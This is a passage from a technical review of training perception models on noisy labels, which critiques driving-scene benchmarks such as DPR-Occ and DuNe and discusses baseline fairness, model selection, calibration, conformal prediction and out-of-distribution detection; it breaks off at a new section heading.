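| DISC | 41.42 | 36.79 | 31.03 | 33.64 | 28.22 | 24.98 |
| NPN | 52.05 | 38.00 | 42.88 | 41.78 | 30.59 | 31.07 |
| DuNe | 56.86 | 42.28 | 52.58 | 52.37 | 37.18 | 43.07 |

With 50 percent label noise, DuNe reaches about 90 percent of the mIoU that plain training achieves with clean labels on SemanticKITTI, and 88 percent on each of the unseen datasets. With 10 percent noise, it beats plain training with clean labels on SemanticPOSS, so part of its advantage must come from something other than resistance to noise, such as mixing scans.

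Kong and colleagues also tested parts of the method on SemanticKITTI at 10 percent noise. Adding PolarMix alone to plain training raised the mIoU to 44.12, and adding NPN alone raised it to 52.05. Together they reached 55.75, not far below the full method. At 50 percent noise, training on the strong version lowered the score to 30.71, so the researchers switched to the weak one. An engineer would need a rough idea of the noise rate to know when to switch.

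As noise increases, DuNe's performance drops mainly on the less common classes. Between 10 and 50 percent noise, its score falls by 0.9 points on road and 1.7 on vegetation, but by 8 on pedestrians and almost 15 on "other vehicles". If the class weights cause plain training to fail on road, DuNe may avoid this because its additional loss terms depend on the network's own predictions and, as printed, have no class weights. Kong and colleagues did not test this explanation.

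### Rare activities of drivers

Methods that select apparently clean examples can lose rare classes in another way. In *Exploring Video-Based Driver Activity Recognition under Noisy Labels*, Fan, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied how to recognize what drivers are doing from videos of the car's interior. They changed 50 or 70 percent of the training labels in the public Drive&Act dataset to other classes at random.

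The method first learns to group similar videos without using the labels. It then smooths the network's predictions within each group and selects the videos whose labels agree well enough with these predictions. It gives the other videos new labels based on the predictions, much as DivideMix does.

The table shows the share of test videos that the two video networks, MViTv2 and the smaller X3D, classified correctly.

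| Training | MViTv2: 50% | MViTv2: 70% | X3D: 50% | X3D: 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 82.08 | 65.89 | 53.38 | 47.69 |
| With selection and relabelling | 84.39 | 71.08 | 57.62 | 53.51 |

Fan and colleagues added a weight for each class that depends on how many of its videos the method selected in the previous epoch. If it selected few, the weight rises and the next selection is more lenient for that class. Without this weight, at 50 percent noise, the method selected no correctly labelled videos from several classes with fewer than 20 examples. Across all classes, it still found 94.8 percent of the correctly labelled videos, and 87.3 percent of its selections were correct, so these averages alone would not have revealed the problem.

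With the adjustment, correct selections rose to 92.1 percent and test accuracy rose from 82.0 to 84.4 percent, and the selection again included clean examples of the rare classes. It is unclear whether the network also learned to recognise those activities, because Fan and colleagues published selection results for each class but not the accuracy for each class. The same danger exists in medicine, where rare phases had high losses in the surgical videos discussed earlier.

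### The same drives at 50 percent noise

OccNL and DGLSS-NL both use SemanticKITTI and include a test at 50 percent noise. Under plain training, OccNL's occupancy model scores 58.42 on road and 0.00 on people, while DGLSS-NL's laser model scores 0.00 on road and 32.68 on people. The tasks and networks also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate a cause. It does show that knowing only the noise rate helps very little in predicting which objects a model will miss.

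Predicting more accurately which objects are lost first requires the error rates of each class, including "empty" or "background", and the class weights in the loss. Multiplying each class's weight by the expected share of its labels takes a few minutes and can reveal a problem before training starts. In the class-dependent matrix near the beginning, annotators label a quarter of person voxels "empty" and almost never make the opposite mistake. With equal weights, the model then predicts a person only if a voxel is at least 2.2 times as likely to contain a person as to be empty. This threshold is slightly stricter than the one at 50 percent noise in OccNL, even though only about 1 percent of all labels would be wrong in a mostly empty street scene.

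## How gains over adapted baselines are measured

Li and colleagues state that DPR-Occ improves mIoU by up to 2.57 points and IoU by up to 13.91 points at 90 percent noise. Both gains are over methods adapted from image classification, all of which did worse than plain training at that noise rate. The gains over plain training are 1.82 and 13.83 points.

### Competitors from image classification

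When researchers define a new task, no method has been designed for it yet, so they can compare their own method only with plain training and with methods made for other tasks. For OccNL, Li and colleagues adapted five such methods. AGCE, ANL, JAL and VBL are robust losses, and SNTD is a distillation method that uses the model from the previous epoch. Each one replaced cross-entropy throughout ProtoOcc.

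They chose methods that need little memory, because 3D occupancy prediction already uses a lot of it. Some image methods store the network's predictions for every training example. With eight billion training voxels and 20 classes, this would take about 640 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

The adapted methods may be weaker here than on images for reasons unrelated to label noise. Robust losses slow learning at first, and training lasts just 20 epochs. With 20 classes, generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.7 initially gives correct labels only about an eighth of their usual effect. DPR-Occ avoids this problem because it uses the ordinary loss alone for 12 epochs and keeps that loss until the end. Li and colleagues mention no such warm-up for the robust losses. Twelve epochs with the ordinary loss followed by a robust loss would have been a closer comparison.

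Li and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difference between images and voxel grids. They point out that most voxels are empty. They also argue that VBL tries to limit gradient variance, which is naturally high for rare classes in sparse 3D data, and that SNTD's previous-epoch model is too unstable to correct labels. They may be right, but a poor adaptation would produce similar scores.

AGCE's results give some reason to doubt that it was tuned well. Generalised cross-entropy turns into ordinary cross-entropy as q approaches zero, and AGCE belongs to the same family, so a wide enough search over its settings should find a version about as good as plain training. Yet AGCE had a lower mIoU than plain training at all three rates of synthetic noise. Li and colleagues write that they "explore their optimal data-sensitive configurations" for the five methods, but they don't say which settings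 they tried or which data they used to choose among them.

### DPR-Occ's gains over plain training

The table shows how far DPR-Occ outperforms the best adapted method and plain training. The best adapted method is the one with the highest score on each measure, so it can differ between columns. At 90 percent noise, the best adapted method is AGCE for mIoU (5.66) and VBL for IoU (21.12).

| Noise rate | mIoU: over best adapted | mIoU: over plain | IoU: over best adapted | IoU: over plain |
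|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +1.16 | +0.43 | −0.48 | −0.22 |
| 70% | +1.15 | +0.74 | +2.44 | +2.47 |
| 90% | +2.57 | +1.82 | +13.91 | +13.83 |

The choice of comparison hardly changes the IoU gain at 90 percent noise, but it does change the mIoU gains, and the one at 50 percent shrinks by almost two-thirds. "Up to" is an odd way to describe the published figures, because they are the smallest margins at 90 percent noise. The margins over SNTD are 7.07 and 31.55 points. Li and colleagues therefore did not inflate their claim by choosing the weakest baseline, but even the strongest of the five was no better than doing nothing about the noise.

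Under trailing noise, DPR-Occ beats the best adapted method in mIoU by 0.40 points at the mild level, 0.27 at the moderate and 0.40 at the severe. In IoU, it is 2.31, 1.68 and 1.62 points below the best adapted method at the same levels. The adapted method with the highest mIoU is SNTD at the mild level, VBL at the moderate and ANL at the severe, which suggests that the differences among the adapted methods are largely due to chance.

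Without a plain-training result for trailing noise, we can't tell whether DPR-Occ improves on plain training there. Under synthetic noise, plain training scored 0.41 to 0.75 mIoU points higher than the best adapted method. If it led by as much under trailing noise, it would also beat DPR-Occ.

Neither Li and colleagues nor Kong and colleagues report repeated runs. A standard deviation of 0.5 points in mIoU between runs is plausible, given how much the truck score jumped. With that much variation, the usual normal approximation gives about 25 runs of each method for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.4 points. Two or three runs of each would be enough for a difference of 1.82 points, and a single run is fairly convincing for a difference of 13.83 points.

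### Simplified methods in the laser benchmark

In DGLSS-NL, Kong and colleagues had to change the three methods they borrowed much more. These methods track individual images through training, but laser points can't be tracked the same way because random augmentation changes which points are present and their number varies from scan to scan.

| Method | With images | With laser points |
|---|---|---|
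| TCL | Separates clean from noisy labels with a statistical model of the features, and learns to give related images similar features | Compares features only for a small set of aligned points and a few pairs of mixed scans |
| DISC | Follows the predictions for each image to select and correct labels | Keeps statistics only for points that reappear across scans |
| NPN | Accumulates predictions for each image to build its candidate labels | Uses the highest prediction in the current batch as the candidate |

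Kong and colleagues explain that the original procedures would be too slow or would lack a stable set of points to work with. The changes are reasonable, but they remove much of what made the methods work on images. For example, NPN's candidates are no longer based on a history of predictions, so they offer less protection against a single confident mistake.

TCL has a lower mIoU than plain training on all three test datasets at 10 and 20 percent noise. Kong and colleagues conclude that TCL does not transfer effectively to laser scans, but their result shows this only for the reduced version of TCL.

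The paper reports that DuNe's average lead over NPN, the best adapted method, is 4.6 points at 10 percent noise, 6.2 at 20 percent and 8.6 at 50 percent. It describes these as results across three test datasets, but the printed averages for DuNe and NPN match the mean of SemanticKITTI and nuScenes alone. Including SemanticPOSS raises the leads to 6.3, 7.9 and 9.7 points, so the apparent mistake understates DuNe's lead.

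The choice of comparison has the opposite effect here from the one in OccNL. DuNe's average gains over plain training are 24.9, 25.7 and 35.0 points. But if class weights caused plain training to fail on the road class, as the scores suggest, much of that gain could come from fixing a badly configured baseline.

### PolarMix and the choice of branch

DuNe also uses PolarMix to mix scans. Kong and colleagues say that all methods had "matched optimization and augmentation", but the scores they list for NPN are identical to those of an ablation without PolarMix. The table gives the mIoU at 10 percent noise.

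| Training | SemanticKITTI | nuScenes | SemanticPOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 32.99 | 21.76 | 22.29 |
| Plain + PolarMix | 44.12 | 33.48 | 43.94 |
| NPN | 52.05 | 38.00 | 42.88 |
| NPN + PolarMix | 55.75 | 35.92 | 38.67 |
| DuNe, weak version of the scans | 54.13 | 36.96 | 48.53 |
| DuNe, strong version of the scans | 56.86 | 42.28 | 52.58 |

On SemanticPOSS, adding PolarMix to plain training nearly doubles the score and beats NPN, even though this setup does nothing to counter label noise. On SemanticKITTI, NPN scores 4.81 points below DuNe, and adding PolarMix to NPN makes up 3.70 of those points.

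On the two unseen datasets, however, PolarMix makes NPN worse. DuNe leads NPN with PolarMix by 6.36 points on nuScenes and 13.91 on SemanticPOSS. PolarMix therefore explains most of DuNe's advantage over NPN on the training dataset but none of it on the other two, where the advantage must come from the rest of DuNe or from chance.

Kong and colleagues also switch DuNe from the strong to the weak version of the scans at 50 percent noise. They argue that the strong version's denser mixed scans provide richer information when most labels are right but amplify errors when many are wrong. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from the same test data as the final scores, and the competing methods had no comparable option.

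If DuNe used the weak version throughout, it would still beat NPN in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and noise rate. Its average lead would fall from 6.3 to 2.2 points at 10 percent noise and from 7.9 to 3.5 at 20 percent. If it used the strong version throughout, it would lose to NPN on all three datasets at 50 percent noise.

### A correction for the known noise

Both research teams generated the noise themselves, so they knew the exact transition matrix, but neither used it to compare its method with forward correction. In OccNL, forward correction would mean multiplying each voxel's 20 probabilities by a 20 × 20 matrix, which takes little extra memory.

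Forward correction seems especially suitable for OccNL because the noise strongly favours "empty". With the exact matrix in the loss, a model that fits the labels perfectly would recover the true probabilities, so at 90 percent noise a class would no longer have to be 19 times as probable as "empty" to be predicted. Applying the inverse matrix to the trained model's outputs would be a cruder test but require no new training.

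The research on images is less encouraging. Toner and Storkey tested forward correction with the true matrix on handwritten digits with symmetric noise. After full training, it raised accuracy from 34.2 percent with plain cross-entropy to 86.8 percent. With early stopping, it raised accuracy only from 88.4 to 92.5 percent. *Unleashing the Potential of Regularization Strategies in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists forward correction at 58.6 percent on CIFAR-10 with 80 percent noise, against 59.3 percent for plain training. On CIFAR-100, forward correction was almost six points worse than plain training.

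Li and colleagues don't explain why they left out this kind of correction. One good reason would be that an engineer with real data doesn't know the matrix. DPR-Occ doesn't need it, so a model trained with the exact matrix would have an unfair advantage. That model would still be a useful reference, because it would show how much of the loss comes from the lopsided noise and how much from the difficulty of learning from so few correct labels.

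### Choosing a model without clean labels

Li and colleagues used the clean-labelled test scenes to decide when to stop training and which settings to use, although they did not simply keep the setting with the highest mIoU. An engineer with only noisy labels needs another way to make these choices.

The stopping rule can matter more than the training method. Ma and colleagues' medical benchmark scored each method three ways: at its best epoch on the clean test images, at the epoch with the highest accuracy on noisy validation labels, and as an average over the last few epochs. The table shows four methods on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images in nine classes, with 50 percent symmetric noise. All figures are averages over three runs.

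| Method | Best epoch | Chosen with noisy labels | Last epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 93.8 | 93.0 | 52.3 |
| SCE, a robust loss | 94.6 | 94.3 | 58.8 |
| VolMinNet, which estimates the transition matrix | 93.0 | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| Co-teaching | 92.8 | 87.7 | 82.8 |

Co-teaching leads plain training by 30.5 points in the last column and trails it by 5.3 in the middle one. Ma and colleagues base their overall ranking on the last five epochs, which favours methods that can train for a long time without memorising labels. This is useful, but on this dataset a noisy validation set gives plain training the same protection against memorisation. Other studies, such as Wang and colleagues' evaluation of the parts of LC-Booster, use the best test accuracy (the first column), which nobody can identify without clean test labels.

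Theory supports using noisy validation labels to choose models in one case. When the noise is symmetric and below the theoretical limit, the better model also scores better on a large enough noisy set. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) argues that even a small noisy set is reliable enough. It also notes that many CIFAR-10 experiments had used 10,000 clean examples for tuning, which someone with a noisy dataset is unlikely to have.

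Toner and Storkey prove that no other kind of noise offers this guarantee for every possible set of models. In one example, they chose the depth of a decision tree using labels, 42 percent of which had been switched to one particular wrong class. The depth that looked best on these noisy labels was 18 points less accurate than the best depth.

Neural networks did much better in Toner and Storkey's tests, which compared using noisy labels and clean ones to decide when to stop training, across ten noisy datasets and six losses. In 93 percent of the combinations, the noisy labels gave a result at least as good as the clean ones or within the margin of error. This criterion is generous when results vary a lot between runs. In one case, an average accuracy of 53.9 percent counts as matching 75.1 percent because the standard deviation over three runs was 27.9 points. Most of the other pairs are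 much closer.

Using noisy validation labels to choose between methods is riskier than using them to decide when to stop training one. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) gives an example with human labels. On the noisy validation labels, a classifier built on features learned without labels reached 46.5 percent accuracy, and one trained with Co-teaching reached 45.9 percent. On clean labels, their accuracies were 65.8 and 69.9 percent, so choosing by noisy accuracy would have selected the worse model.

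Noisy validation labels could also be badly misleading in OccNL. In the previous section's example of voxels that probably belong to a person, a model that erases the person would match three times as many labels at 90 percent noise as a model that finds the person.

The results of Ma and colleagues at 90 percent symmetric noise look like another such failure. If every label selected for corruption changes to a different class, then with nine classes, noise above 88.9 percent makes the true label rarer than any of the wrong ones. CoDis, a method that selects examples whose labels are probably correct, reached 24.5 percent accuracy at its best epoch. At the epoch chosen with noisy labels, it reached 2.3 percent, far below the 11 percent expected from guessing.

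*When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (2023) reports that most of the methods it tested performed better when their settings and stopping points were chosen using clean validation labels. A comparison is therefore unfair if only some methods had clean validation labels.

### Re-evaluations of earlier methods

Several studies have found that simple methods do better than previously reported when researchers take as much care with them as with more complex ones. Kang and colleagues kept the ordinary cross-entropy loss and added three common techniques: stronger augmentation, a sudden cut in the learning rate to 1 percent of its value, and a running average of the model's weights. The table shows accuracy under symmetric noise.

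| Method | CIFAR-10: 40% | CIFAR-10: 80% | CIFAR-100: 40% | CIFAR-100: 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 82.7 | 59.3 | 52.5 | 23.0 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 89.3 | 70.6 | 62.3 | 19.3 |
| CTRR, the strongest specialised method | 92.2 | 83.7 | 65.3 | 43.7 |
| Cross-entropy with the three techniques | 92.2 | 77.4 | 70.2 | 47.1 |

The simple recipe had the highest accuracy in nine of the ten settings tested, but the comparison has the same weakness as the one in DGLSS-NL. The competitors' results came from another paper, and those methods might also have improved with the three techniques. The more reliable finding is that the techniques roughly doubled the accuracy of cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 at 80 percent noise.

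DPR-Occ uses a running average of the model's weights as its teacher. The adapted methods and plain training apparently had no such teacher. Evaluating an averaged copy of the plainly trained model would show how much of the 13.83-point gain in IoU comes from averaging alone. Giving SNTD the same teacher would test Li and colleagues' explanation for its collapse.

Using the same training settings for every method is not necessarily fair either. *Learning under Temporal Label Noise* (2024) does this "to be fair", because tuning each method would have required clean labels. *Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) argues against using one learning rate for losses whose gradients differ in size, because a rate that suits cross-entropy may be too low for a robust loss. It instead gives every method the same search procedure and number of trials.

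*A Framework using Contrastive Learning for Classification with Noisy Labels* (2021) tested learning rates from 0.001 to 1 on CIFAR-100 with 80 percent noise. At low rates, cross-entropy was competitive and a robust loss learned too little. At higher rates, cross-entropy memorised wrong labels and the robust loss did well. Testing only one rate could therefore have made either loss look better.

Tuning can also change how methods rank. *crowd-hpo* (2025), a study of labels from several annotators, found large gains and different rankings when it tuned each method on clean validation data instead of using default settings. Settings chosen using criteria designed for noisy validation labels also performed much better than the defaults.

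Both DPR-Occ and NPN use partial-label learning, where the same problems have appeared. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared 27 algorithms on 11 datasets in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms*. Many simple algorithms matched or beat more complicated ones that needed more computation, and none was best in every case. The researchers also found that two earlier papers ranked the same algorithms differently despite using identical code, networks and datasets, probably because the papers split the data or chose settings slightly differently.

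Most of these algorithms had relied on clean validation labels to choose their settings. Many of them worked better with their default settings and the clean examples added to the training data. An engineer with a small trusted set of driving scenes should therefore try training on it before using it all for tuning.

One alternative is to choose the model whose predictions most often fall within the candidate sets of held-out examples. Wang, Wu and colleagues prove that this method selects the more accurate model if wrong candidates are added uniformly at random. It would not work for DPR-Occ, whose candidates come from its own teacher. If the teacher and the model both label a pedestrian as a bush, the prediction is wrong but still falls within the candidate set.

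### Elements of a fair comparison

A fair test of DPR-Occ would first compare it with plain training at every noise level, including trailing noise. Nine runs, three at each trailing level, would be enough to show whether DPR-Occ's mIoU is clearly higher than plain training's or about the same. A second version of plain training should use averaged weights and any augmentation DPR-Occ uses. For DGLSS-NL, the equivalent would be plain training with PolarMix, with and without the class weights.

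For each adapted method, the researchers should first reproduce a published result on images to check that their code works. They should then list what they changed for the new task and test the most important changes on images too. If NPN also does poorly on CIFAR without its history of predictions, its result on laser scans is weak evidence about the original method. The researchers should also include forward correction with the exact matrix in the table and note that it uses information the other methods don't have.

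Every method, including plain training, should get the same number of trials to tune its learning rate, warm-up and other settings. To claim that a method learns from noisy data alone, researchers should choose these settings using noisy labels from a held-out part of the training data. That part should be a whole drive, because neighbouring frames of one drive are nearly identical. If researchers use clean labels, all methods should have access to them, and the paper should report how many were used. A method whose settings depend on the noise rate should also have to estimate that rate.

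Each repetition should randomly corrupt the labels anew, and all methods should use the same corrupted labels so that none gets an easier set. The paper should report the difference between methods for each repetition, separately for people, bicyclists and the other classes. The researchers should score the models on the clean test drive once, and only after fixing all settings.

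## Confidence and unfamiliar inputs after training on noisy labels

Accuracy and IoU depend only on which class a model ranks first. A car or a hospital also uses the probability the model gives that class, for example to decide whether to brake or call a doctor. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80 percent of the voxels it gives an 80 percent chance of being a person should belong to people. A safety system also needs to recognise inputs unlike anything in its training data, and its answers shouldn't change when someone deliberately alters the input slightly. Label noise can damage all of these properties while accuracy hardly falls.

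### Probabilities that shrink with the noise

Under symmetric noise, a model that fits the noisy labels exactly gives class k the probability η/(K − 1) + s p(k), as derived earlier. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (Olmin and Lindsten, 2021) proves this formula for error rates that may vary between inputs. It shows that the most probable class stays the same but the model is no longer calibrated. The table applies the formula to 20 classes.

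| True probability | Output at 50% noise, always moved | Output at 90% noise, always moved | Output at 90% noise, redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.145 |
| 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.089 | 0.125 |
| 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.074 | 0.095 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

With 90 percent always-moved labels, the model gives a parked car in plain view a probability of 0.10. It is right about such cars every time, but its confidence implies it is wrong nine times out of ten. Validation labels with the same noise would hide the problem, because the model's predictions would match only 10 percent of them.

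Many systems ignore predictions below a fixed confidence. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, tested five object detectors on stop signs and set every probability below 0.20 to zero. They chose that value for their scenario, which did not involve label noise. If a detector were trained on 20 classes with always-moved labels, the same threshold would keep an object only if its true probability was at least 37 percent at 50 percent noise, or 62 percent at 70 percent noise. Above 80 percent noise, the threshold would discard every object.

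Even when the threshold doesn't discard every prediction, shrunken probabilities can delay a car's response to a sign. If the model's confidence in the sign rises as the car approaches, the shrunken probabilities cross the threshold later, perhaps too late for the car to stop. By Vassilev and colleagues' formula, a car at 30 miles per hour with a reaction time of one second needs 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt.

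A known transition matrix repairs this in principle. For 20 classes and 90 percent always-moved labels, inverting the formula gives

p = 19q − 0.9

where q is the model's output, so 0.10 becomes 1 again. But an error of 0.01 in the output becomes an error of 0.19 in the corrected probability. The noise rate also has to be accurate. An engineer who assumes 88 percent noise instead of 90 would correct the parked car's probability to only 0.73.

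Temperature scaling is a simpler fix. It divides the model's logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, by a single number chosen on validation data. However, a single number can't undo the effect of the noise for both clear and ambiguous inputs. Suppose an engineer uses clean labels to choose a number that raises the parked car's probability from 0.10 to 0.99. A voxel that is a person with probability 0.80 and empty with probability 0.20 then gets a probability of 0.96 for "person" instead of 0.80.

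Robust losses don't solve the problem either. Olmin and Lindsten prove that symmetric losses do not guarantee calibration, even with clean labels. Take the 1 − p loss and a dark shape that is a person with probability 0.6 and a post with probability 0.4. The average loss is

0.6 × [1 − p(person)] + 0.4 × [1 − p(post)]

and it is lowest when the model gives "person" a probability of 1. The model would claim certainty and be right 60 percent of the time. Ideal training with cross-entropy on noisy labels thus makes a model underconfident, while this loss makes it overconfident.

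In a small example with two classes of points, Olmin and Lindsten flipped 20 percent of the labels and trained a network with early stopping. It reached 98.4 percent accuracy, compared with 99.2 percent for clean labels, but its predictions were clearly less certain. Training for longer would not necessarily help, because a network that starts memorising wrong labels moves away from the ideal solution.

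### Conformal prediction with noisy labels

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of classes, such as "person or post", that contains the right label at a chosen rate. For a rate of 90 percent, a common version works as follows:

1. An engineer sets aside labelled examples that the model did not train on, called the calibration set.
2. For each one, the software calculates a score, such as 1 minus the model's probability for the example's label.
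3. It sorts the scores and takes a cutoff that about 90 percent of them do not exceed. With 999 examples, this is the 900th smallest score.
4. For a new input, the set contains every class whose score does not exceed the cutoff.

The guarantee holds even for a bad model, which produces larger sets, as long as new inputs resemble the calibration examples. But it applies only to labels like those in the calibration set. If those labels are noisy, the sets cover 90 percent of noisy labels.

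Symmetric noise usually makes the sets too large rather than too small. It has the same effect as keeping a share s of the labels and redrawing the rest from all K classes. If c is the share of sets that contain the true class and m is the average number of classes in a set, then

coverage of noisy labels = s × c + (1 − s) × m/K

The last fraction, m/K, is the coverage of random sets of the same size. As long as the model's sets have higher coverage than random ones, c is higher than the coverage of noisy labels, so the guarantee is conservative. The next table shows how large the sets become for 20 classes and a 90 percent target, even if the model always ranks the true class first.

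| Noise rate, always moved | Average number of classes in a set |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 |
| 20% | 10.5 |
| 50% | 16.2 |
| 70% | 17.3 |
| 90% | 17.9 |

A set of 18 classes almost certainly includes the right one, but it is no use to a planner.

When errors favour one wrong class, the guarantee can fail. Suppose the calibration set has 1,000 distant objects, made up of 800 correctly labelled bushes and 200 pedestrians. Annotators label 70 percent of the pedestrians as vegetation, and the model has learned exactly these probabilities. The scores are 0 for the bushes, 0.3 for the 140 pedestrians labelled "vegetation" and 0.7 for the other 60. For a target of 90 percent, the cutoff is the 901st score, which is 0.3, so the set for every distant pedestrian contains only "vegetation". The sets cover 94 percent of the noisy labels but only 80 percent of the true classes, because they miss every pedestrian.

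If someone corrects the labels of these 1,000 objects, the same model gives safe sets without retraining. All 200 pedestrians then have a score of 0.7, the cutoff rises to 0.7, and each pedestrian's set contains both "vegetation" and "pedestrian".

An engineer who knows the transition matrix can calibrate on noisy labels. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* lists producing smaller, more informative conformal sets as one use of a good estimate of the matrix. For symmetric noise, the engineer can solve the coverage formula for c and choose the cutoff at which c, rather than the noisy coverage, reaches 90 percent.

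This takes far more labels, because dividing by s also magnifies random errors. With clean labels, 900 independent examples are enough to measure a coverage of 90 percent with a standard error of one point. With 20 classes, 90 percent of labels switched to a wrong class, and prediction sets of one class, the same precision takes about 310,000 examples. A single street scene with two million voxels is not enough, because its voxels are not independent examples.

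The correction also assumes the error rates are the same throughout a class, but they are different for the distant pedestrians. The calibration set therefore has to include clean labels for them. It also needs enough distant pedestrians to calibrate them separately, because a guarantee for all objects together permits a high miss rate in a small group.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

A classifier trained on animals and vehicles will assign one of its classes to a picture of a house number. Out-of-distribution detectors give each input a score and flag the input as unfamiliar if the score is too low. The simplest score is the model's highest class probability. Other scores are based on how far the network's features for the input are from those of the training images.

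In the ideal case, symmetric noise with one fixed rate shrinks the differences between inputs' highest probabilities but keeps their order, so it should not affect the simplest detector. With 20 classes and 90 percent of labels moved to a wrong class, the highest probability is 0.10 for an object whose class is certain and 0.05 for an input that could be anything, so small errors in the outputs can reverse their order. If label error rates vary between inputs, the order can reverse even with ideal training.

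Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, tested 20 methods for detecting unfamiliar images on 396 classifiers. The classifiers covered three types of network and 22 sets of training labels for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a collection of clothing photographs. In the noisy sets, between 9 and 40 percent of the labels were wrong, either from real errors or from synthetic noise at the same rate. The unfamiliar images included handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and food.

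The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector scores a random familiar image higher than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50 percent. The table shows each detector's best result across networks, training runs and stopping points.

| Detector | CIFAR-10: clean | 9% human errors | 40% human errors | 40% uniform | CIFAR-100: clean | 40% human errors | 40% uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
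| Highest probability | 91.3 | 85.2 | 82.5 | 80.1 | 79.9 | 70.9 | 66.9 |
| Nearest training images | 93.6 | 90.1 | 86.3 | 84.1 | 83.3 | 75.7 | 71.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class | 96.1 | 87.9 | 86.7 | 89.2 | 80.1 | 75.0 | 73.5 |
| GRAM, feature statistics from several layers | 94.5 | 89.5 | 88.6 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 82.6 |

Across all classifiers for CIFAR-10, the median AUROC fell by more than 5 points at 9 percent noise. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that uniform noise generally did more damage than human errors at the same rate, the reverse of the pattern for accuracy in earlier sections. They explain that human errors cluster on certain images, so the network can stay confident about the rest, whereas uniform noise lowers its confidence on all images. There are exceptions, such as GRAM on CIFAR-100.

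More seriously, the highest-probability detector separated familiar images that the classifier gets wrong from unfamiliar images no better than chance, with a median AUROC of about 50 percent. Only four of the 20 detectors had a median of at least 60 percent, and all four use features rather than class probabilities alone.

The overall AUROC is an average over familiar images, so this weakness lowers it more as the classifier's accuracy falls. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 92 percent on correctly classified images and 50 percent on misclassified ones. The overall AUROC is 89.9 percent if the classifier is right 95 percent of the time, but 75.2 percent if it is right 60 percent of the time, even though the detector's scores on the two kinds of image are the same in both cases.

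Early stopping helped almost every detector. Added label noise made detectors worse at spotting unfamiliar bird species and aircraft models, even when the networks had been pretrained on ImageNet.

In *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room*, Al Azad and Ibrahim (2025) tested whether training methods for noisy labels also improve detection of unfamiliar images. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 10, 30 or 50 percent always-moved labels. They set each detector to accept 95 percent of familiar images and counted how many unfamiliar ones it also accepted, averaged over six datasets. Every training method in the table except the one in the first row uses distances to the nearest training images for detection.

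| Training or detector | 10% noise | 30% noise | 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, plain training | 60.4 | 62.6 | 76.1 |
| Nearest training images, no protection against noise | 33.8 | 36.4 | 49.7 |
| Co-teaching | 75.8 | 82.0 | 83.7 |
| DivideMix | 56.2 | 38.2 | 38.8 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 20.2 | 30.8 | 39.9 |
| VolMinNet, with an estimated transition matrix | 16.6 | 27.8 | 34.0 |
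| CM, with an estimated transition matrix | 18.5 | 23.9 | 31.4 |
| NOODLE, their own method | 13.3 | 19.6 | 27.3 |

NOODLE combines a noise-robust loss with a penalty on the network's features. In each batch, it finds as many main directions in the features as there are classes and penalises the part of each image's features that lies outside them. This should keep images of one class close together even when their labels disagree.

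At 50 percent noise, NOODLE still accepted more than a quarter of the unfamiliar images and led CM by four points. Part of that lead may come from using NOODLE's best variants in the main results. Some competing detectors also seem to have worked badly for reasons other than noise. Even with clean training labels, CIDER and SSD+ accepted 98 and 99 percent of unfamiliar images, while guessing would accept 95 percent.

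Noise-robust training lost most of its advantage when the label errors came from humans. On the noisiest labels in CIFAR-10N, where 40 percent are wrong, the unprotected nearest-image detector accepted 32.5 percent of unfamiliar images. The noise-robust competitors accepted between 34.5 and 82.1 percent, and NOODLE accepted 27.9 percent. Good results with symmetric noise are therefore weak evidence of good detection after training on labels from real annotators. Neither team tested noise above 50 percent.

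### Memorised labels and adversarial examples

Memorising wrong labels can also make a network easier to attack. A network that fits every training label gives the wrong answer at each mislabelled training image. If a new image lies close enough to one of these, an attacker can alter it slightly to get the same wrong answer. Suppose n training images are within the attacker's reach and their labels are wrong independently with probability η. The chance that at least one is wrong is

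1 − (1 − η)ⁿ

With five such images, the chance is 41 percent at 10 percent noise and 97 percent at 50 percent. Accuracy on ordinary test images can stay high, because the regions with wrong answers may be too small to contain many of them.

The weak point in this argument is n, because two different photographs usually differ by much more than an adversarial attack is allowed to change, so there may be no training image within reach. The danger then depends on how far from each training image the network keeps giving the wrong answer, which only an experiment can show. Recorded drives contain images that are closer together. When a car waits at a traffic light, consecutive frames are nearly identical, and independent noise gives them different labels. A network can memorise those labels only by changing its answer over tiny differences in the input.

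Early stopping and other protections against memorisation should remove this particular weakness, but they don't make a network safe from attack, since networks trained on clean labels also have adversarial examples.

Researchers rarely vary the training labels when they test detectors on altered road scenes. Vassilev and colleagues simulated vandalised and partly hidden stop signs, but all their detectors had been trained on the same public dataset, COCO. Researchers could isolate the effect of label noise by training copies of one detector with different amounts of it, then attacking each copy with the same method and strength.

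### Measuring confidence in occupancy prediction

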